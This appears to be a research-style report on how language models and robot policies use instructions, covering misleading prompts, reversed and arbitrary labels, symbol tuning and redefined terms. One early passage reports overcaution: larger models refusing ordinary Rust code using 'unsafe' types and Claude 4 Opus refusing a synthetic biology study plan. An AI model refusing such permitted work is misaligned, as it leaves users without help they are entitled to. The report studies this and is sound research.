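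Rewriting a message can also help show whether a misreading comes from the wording or the reader. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) studied messages that one model sends to another, such as "prioritise urgent cases" in a medical queue. One model may take "urgent" to mean severe symptoms, and another, little time left. They asked each receiving model to pick the task the message described, separately from carrying it out. Misreading rates differed between models by a factor of 4 to 13, so the reader clearly matters. But rewriting the messages cut misreadings by 44%, mostly through a repair that helped every model, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the wording. In another experiment, learning more about the receiver before sending a message lowered the misreading rate only from 3.84% to 3.79%.

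Zhang and colleagues did not revise a principle and run the judges again. Their comparisons between developers can't replace that test. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility in their replies, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency, but each company has its own principles and its own training data, so such patterns could come from either or both.

In a few cases, the principles are unlikely to be the cause. A user asked for code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Some larger models refused while smaller ones helped, perhaps because the larger ones had more safety training. Claude 4 Opus also refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology because of a safety filter that Anthropic had added to that model, so rewording a principle would not have changed the refusal.

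## Misleading instructions and reversed answer words

A wrong instruction tests whether a model uses the instruction at all, which is a more basic question than how it chooses between readings of an ambiguous one. If a model does its usual task equally well when the prompt asks for a different one, its success with the correct prompt can't have depended much on the wording.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran an early version of this test. The models read two sentences and had to decide whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". Webson and Pavlick wrote over 30 templates for the question and combined them with 13 sets of answer words.

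| Kind of template | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Instructive | [First sentence] Are we justified in saying that "[second sentence]"? |
| Moderately misleading | [First sentence] Can that be paraphrased as "[second sentence]"? |
| Extremely misleading | [First sentence] Is this a sports news? [Second sentence] |
| Irrelevant | [First sentence] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[Second sentence]"? |
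| Empty | [First sentence] [Second sentence] |

An answer counted as correct only if it was right about whether the second sentence followed from the first, whatever the template asked. Most of the eight models trained on 4 to 256 labelled examples written in the template. GPT-3, the largest, saw 16 examples in its prompt instead. All eight did about as well with the irrelevant templates as with the instructive ones. Six did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading template, but the kind varied by model. GPT-3 did worse only with the empty template.

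A person who was asked about sports news but saw 32 examples that answered a different question would probably also learn to ignore the question. Prompts without examples are therefore better evidence. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, scored 78% both with the prompt "Are we justified in saying" and with a prompt about whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7% on the second prompt.

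T0++'s scores without examples differed significantly between the kinds of template, so the templates had some effect on it. Two of the models also did much worse with the irrelevant templates when Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and question marks. The layout may have helped these models recognise the task even when the words didn't describe it.

### "Yes", "cat" and "no"

The answer words had a much larger effect than the templates. With the best instructive template and 32 training examples, the baseline model's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant this. Models also learned slowly with arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog". Even with "agree" and "disagree", they did worse than with "yes" and "no" until they had seen 256 examples.

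A misleading question with the usual answer words could work better than a clear question with arbitrary ones. T0 learned the task faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" answered with "yes" or "no" than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that" answered with "cat" or "dog".

Webson and Pavlick contrast this with an experiment in which adults had to match an arbitrary shape to the larger of two quantities and reached 60% accuracy after 18 trials. Many models struggled to reach 60% with arbitrary answer words even after 64 examples. The comparison is not quite fair, because it is easier to see which of two quantities is larger than to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

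### Random labels and reversed labels

Most users put their examples in the prompt rather than training a model on them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels on such examples need to be right. They gave models 16 examples with randomly chosen labels and measured how often the models still answered new questions correctly. They tested six language models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets and calculated each model's answers in two ways.

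Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Changing other parts of the examples lowered scores more. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences usually led to a drop of 3 to 16 points, and replacing the label names with random English words led to a drop of 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels were available.

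Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead. In the extreme version, every positive film review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model reversed most of its answers but not all. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-3's fell only to about chance.

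Random and reversed labels provide different evidence, which may explain why the labels hardly mattered in the first study but changed most answers in the second. Reversed labels all support the opposite of the usual meaning. With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct, so they don't consistently support either the usual meaning or its opposite.

The Bayes rule from the start of this report shows the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, and that each label fits one of the two meanings nine times as well as the other:

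odds after n reversed examples = 1,000 / 9ⁿ

After four reversed examples, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the reversed meaning. After 16 examples, half of them reversed, the evidence cancels out and the odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning.

The models also differed. Min and colleagues found that examples usually kept most of their benefit even when every label was wrong, but they tested only models in the range that Wei and colleagues classed as small, which includes GPT-3. Such models may learn less from each label. If each reversed example multiplies the odds of the reversed meaning by only 1.2 instead of nine, the usual meaning is still favored by about 3 to 1 after 32 examples.

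The strength of the prior concept matters too. When Bigelow and colleagues reversed the sentiment labels for financial news, their model needed many more examples to follow the reversal than to adopt a persona.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to overcome. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) reports a consistent result for fairly small open models. When they used examples to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services, the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 42% without meaningful label names.

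### Training on meaningless labels

Training a model to follow instructions can make it rely more on familiar label names. With fully reversed labels, Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. This is probably because the training used ordinary label names, so a model could often do well by relying on their meaning. Instruction training still helped with the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", where the small Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the small PaLM.

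In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues tried to correct this by training Flan-PaLM further on examples with arbitrary labels. They took 22 datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the label names with symbols from a set of about 30,000, including numbers, strings of letters and unrelated words, so the model could find the right answer only by working out from the examples what each symbol stood for. The table shows average accuracy before and after this training on 11 other datasets, on which random guessing averages 42.4%.

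| What the prompt contained besides examples | 8B model | 62B model | 540B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual label names and an instruction | 63.9% → 57.6% | 74.3% → 75.5% | 82.2% → 84.4% |
| Usual label names only | 61.6% → 54.3% | 70.0% → 70.8% | 77.4% → 78.8% |
| Instruction only | 42.4% → 58.2% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% |
| Neither | 44.2% → 52.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

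Symbol tuning helped most when the label names had no useful meaning. It made the smallest model perform worse with ordinary label names, perhaps because the model had partly unlearned what they meant.

Symbol tuning raised accuracy on reversed labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points, even though none of the training labels had been reversed. Unlike in the earlier study, a high score here means following the reversal. But the models started far below chance and, on average, ended up no better than chance. They became much less likely to follow the labels' usual meaning, but they reliably followed the examples on only some datasets.

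Later tests on open models had similar results. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters followed reversed sentiment labels about half the time. It also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate seems to be zero by definition, since it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

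Further training can help where examples in the prompt don't. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. A model given only examples in its prompt did poorly, while fine-tuned models did much better.

### Which parts of a task definition models use

A written definition might add little if label names matter this much. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, using 757 training tasks, 119 test tasks and models of up to 3 billion parameters. They divided each task's definition into parts, such as the description of the input, the list of labels and the label definitions, and retrained the models with one part removed at a time. The table shows their largest model's scores on classification tasks, which measure how closely its outputs matched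 the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Every prompt also contained two worked examples.

| Definition in the prompt | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full definition | 70.8 |
| Full definition with its words in random order | 64.1 |
| No description of the input | 64.9 |
| No label names or label definitions | 55.3 |
| No definition at all | 55.6 |
| A short form with the task's category, subject and labels | 73.4 |

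Without any information about the labels, the rest of the definition did not help this model. The short form, which listed the labels without defining them, scored slightly higher than the full text. An automatic method could also delete about 60% of the words in the definitions without lowering the scores.

Yin and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the input are unnecessary. This holds for the smaller models, but the largest lost six points on classification without them. Larger models may make more use of these descriptions.

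The most relevant result is a comparison of familiar and new label names. On tasks whose label names had appeared in training, removing the definitions lowered scores by 13.2 points, while removing the list of names made no difference. On tasks with new label names, removing the list lowered scores by 15.9 points and removing the definitions lowered them by 6.1. Yin and colleagues suggest that definitions help a model separate the different meanings of one name. If "yes" was an answer in hundreds of training tasks, the prompt doesn't have to list it as a possible answer, but does have to define it for the current task. The two groups contained different tasks, though, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

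### When the correct answer is a failure

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, brought the wrong-instruction test to newer models. Their instructions were clear but conflicted with the usual task. Qwen3.5 models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite sentiment of a text, or give twice the answer to a maths problem. They measured how often a model kept to the usual task when it knew the answer:

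failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the usual instruction

"Correctly" always refers to the usual task, so a model that answers correctly under the conflicting instruction has failed to follow it. The table shows one dataset for each task.

| Model size | Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Give the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
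| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The two smallest models almost always chose the correct option when the prompt asked for a wrong one. The task may have been hard for them, but guessing at random among the four options would have failed only 25% of the time, so they must have been strongly biased toward the familiar task of choosing the correct option.

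The sentiment results are harder to interpret. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' thinking and looked only at the first word of the answer. The instruction included "First determine the correct sentiment of the text", but the models had no room to write that sentiment down before reversing it. Some of the failures may come from this limit rather than from ignoring the instruction.

The maths results have the opposite problem. The formula counts only the original answer as a failure, so a model that gave neither the original answer nor its double was counted as having followed the instruction. The two smallest models also solved only about 16 and 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems on average, so their failure rates on that dataset are based on very few cases.

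Wording mattered most for the medium-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three versions of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points. The model must have followed some versions far more often than others, although the correct response to all three was the opposite label.

### Redefined words and leading models

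In one large test, the most capable models followed explicit redefinitions almost every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both used the usual meaning on about 98% of items, so the instruction must have caused the change. The smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0%.

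Two slightly older tests are less encouraging. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) gave three leading models 30 problems about logic and circuits, some of which redefined familiar operators, and the models kept returning to the usual meanings. Thirty problems are too few for a precise failure rate, and the researchers designed them as traps. A redefined operator may also be harder to handle than a single redefined word, because the model has to apply the new meaning at every step. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested eight kinds of instruction that go against habits from training, and the best models of the time often kept to those habits.

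In all of these tests, the unusual request was stated in words. There seem to be no published tests that give the leading models of 2026 examples with reversed labels without mentioning the reversal, so it isn't clear whether these models still have the weakness that symbol tuning was meant to fix.

### A robot that hears the wrong name

A correct instruction can also look more useful than it is when something else reveals the task. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied this with robot policies, models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in groups of ten. For each task, they gave the policy the instruction for another task in the same group but left the scene and the test for success unchanged. A policy that followed the wrong instruction would usually fail, so success meant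 it hadn't needed the correct instruction.

They calculated the share of a policy's success that depended on the instruction:

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

A policy called OpenVLA-OFT gave very different results in three of the groups.

| Group of tasks | What differs between tasks | Success with the wrong instruction | Language share |
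| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Which object to fetch | 96% | 2% |
| Spatial | Which of two black bowls to pick up | 74% | about 24% |
| Goal | What to do in one shared scene | 0% | 100% |

In the Object group, the policy could recognise from the scene which object it had fetched there during training. It fetched that object 96% of the time even when the instruction named another, so a user who wanted something else from the same scene would usually get the wrong object. An ordinary test always names the correct object, so the policy's high score on one would be easy to mistake for evidence that it understood the names.

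The Goal tasks all take place in one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The policy did well with the correct instruction and never succeeded with the wrong one, so it clearly could use language when nothing else identified the task.

The older OpenVLA policy depended on the instruction for 97% to 100% of its success in every group, but this doesn't make it better at understanding language. On the Spatial tasks, its success fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when the instruction was a paraphrase of the one used in training. Paraphrases caused a clearly measurable drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Goal tasks, where its success fell by 10.4 points. On the Object tasks, even the wrong instruction hardly reduced its success, so a paraphrase could hardly do so either. A model can therefore get good results with many wordings either because it understands all of them or because it ignores the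 instruction.

Testing a model with wrong instructions can show whether it succeeds with paraphrases because it follows them or because it ignores instructions altogether. When Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on paraphrased instructions, its success rate with paraphrases on the Spatial tasks rose to 83.6%, while its success rate with wrong instructions stayed at 2.8%, so it had learned to handle new wordings without ignoring the instructions.

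The language share is an upper limit, since a wrong instruction can also make a policy fail at something it would have done correctly with no instruction. A blank instruction would avoid this problem, but the policy never saw one in training and might behave oddly. The results also come only from simulations.

When the prompt asked about grammar, T0++ apparently got its real task from the sentences, the layout and the answer words, much as the robot got its task from the scene.

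### Obeying, keeping the usual meaning or asking

These tests count only one response to a strange label as right, but in practice the right response depends on why the label is strange. If a contract defines an ordinary word narrowly, a model answering questions about the contract should use that definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* gives examples in which GPT-5.6 Terra answered such questions correctly with the definition but wrongly without it, because the word's ordinary meaning was broader. Political codebooks also deliberately use familiar names in unusual senses.

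Sometimes the strange label is a mistake. If two of 16 examples are mislabeled, the user almost certainly wants the model to ignore those two, so the tolerance for wrong labels that Min and colleagues found is useful. Symbol tuning might reduce that tolerance by making a model rely more on each label, though it could also help the model detect that the other 14 examples agree.

Keeping a term's usual meaning can also hide an error that the user wants to find. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot errors in deliberately damaged definitions. None noticed that the definition of "conversational" no longer required the exchange to be between the user and the system. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition after supplying the missing condition in its reasoning. Supplying the condition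 would help a user who only wanted to apply the term, but not one who had asked whether the definition was right.

An explicit redefinition is better evidence of intent than reversed examples without explanation. Someone who writes "in this document, X means Y" has probably thought about it, whereas a swapped spreadsheet column could reverse 16 labels by accident. It is therefore more understandable for a model to resist unexplained reversed labels than to give the correct option when clearly asked for a wrong one.

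When the evidence is unclear, the value of asking grows with the size of the job:

expected wrong labels if the model obeys = probability of a mistake × number of texts affected

Suppose a hospital's labelling guide defines URGENT as "can wait a week" and ROUTINE as "needs a doctor today". Even a 2% chance that someone swapped the definitions by mistake would mean an average of 200 wrong labels if the model followed them on 10,000 messages. Asking the hospital would be well worth the delay. For a single message about a word in a game, the model can follow the definition without asking.

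If nobody is available to answer, consistency matters more than guessing the intention correctly. When a model follows the guide on every message and mentions the odd definitions, someone can correct any mistake by swapping the two labels. But if it follows the guide on only about half of the messages, as the small models did with reversed sentiment labels, someone will have to reread all 10,000 messages.
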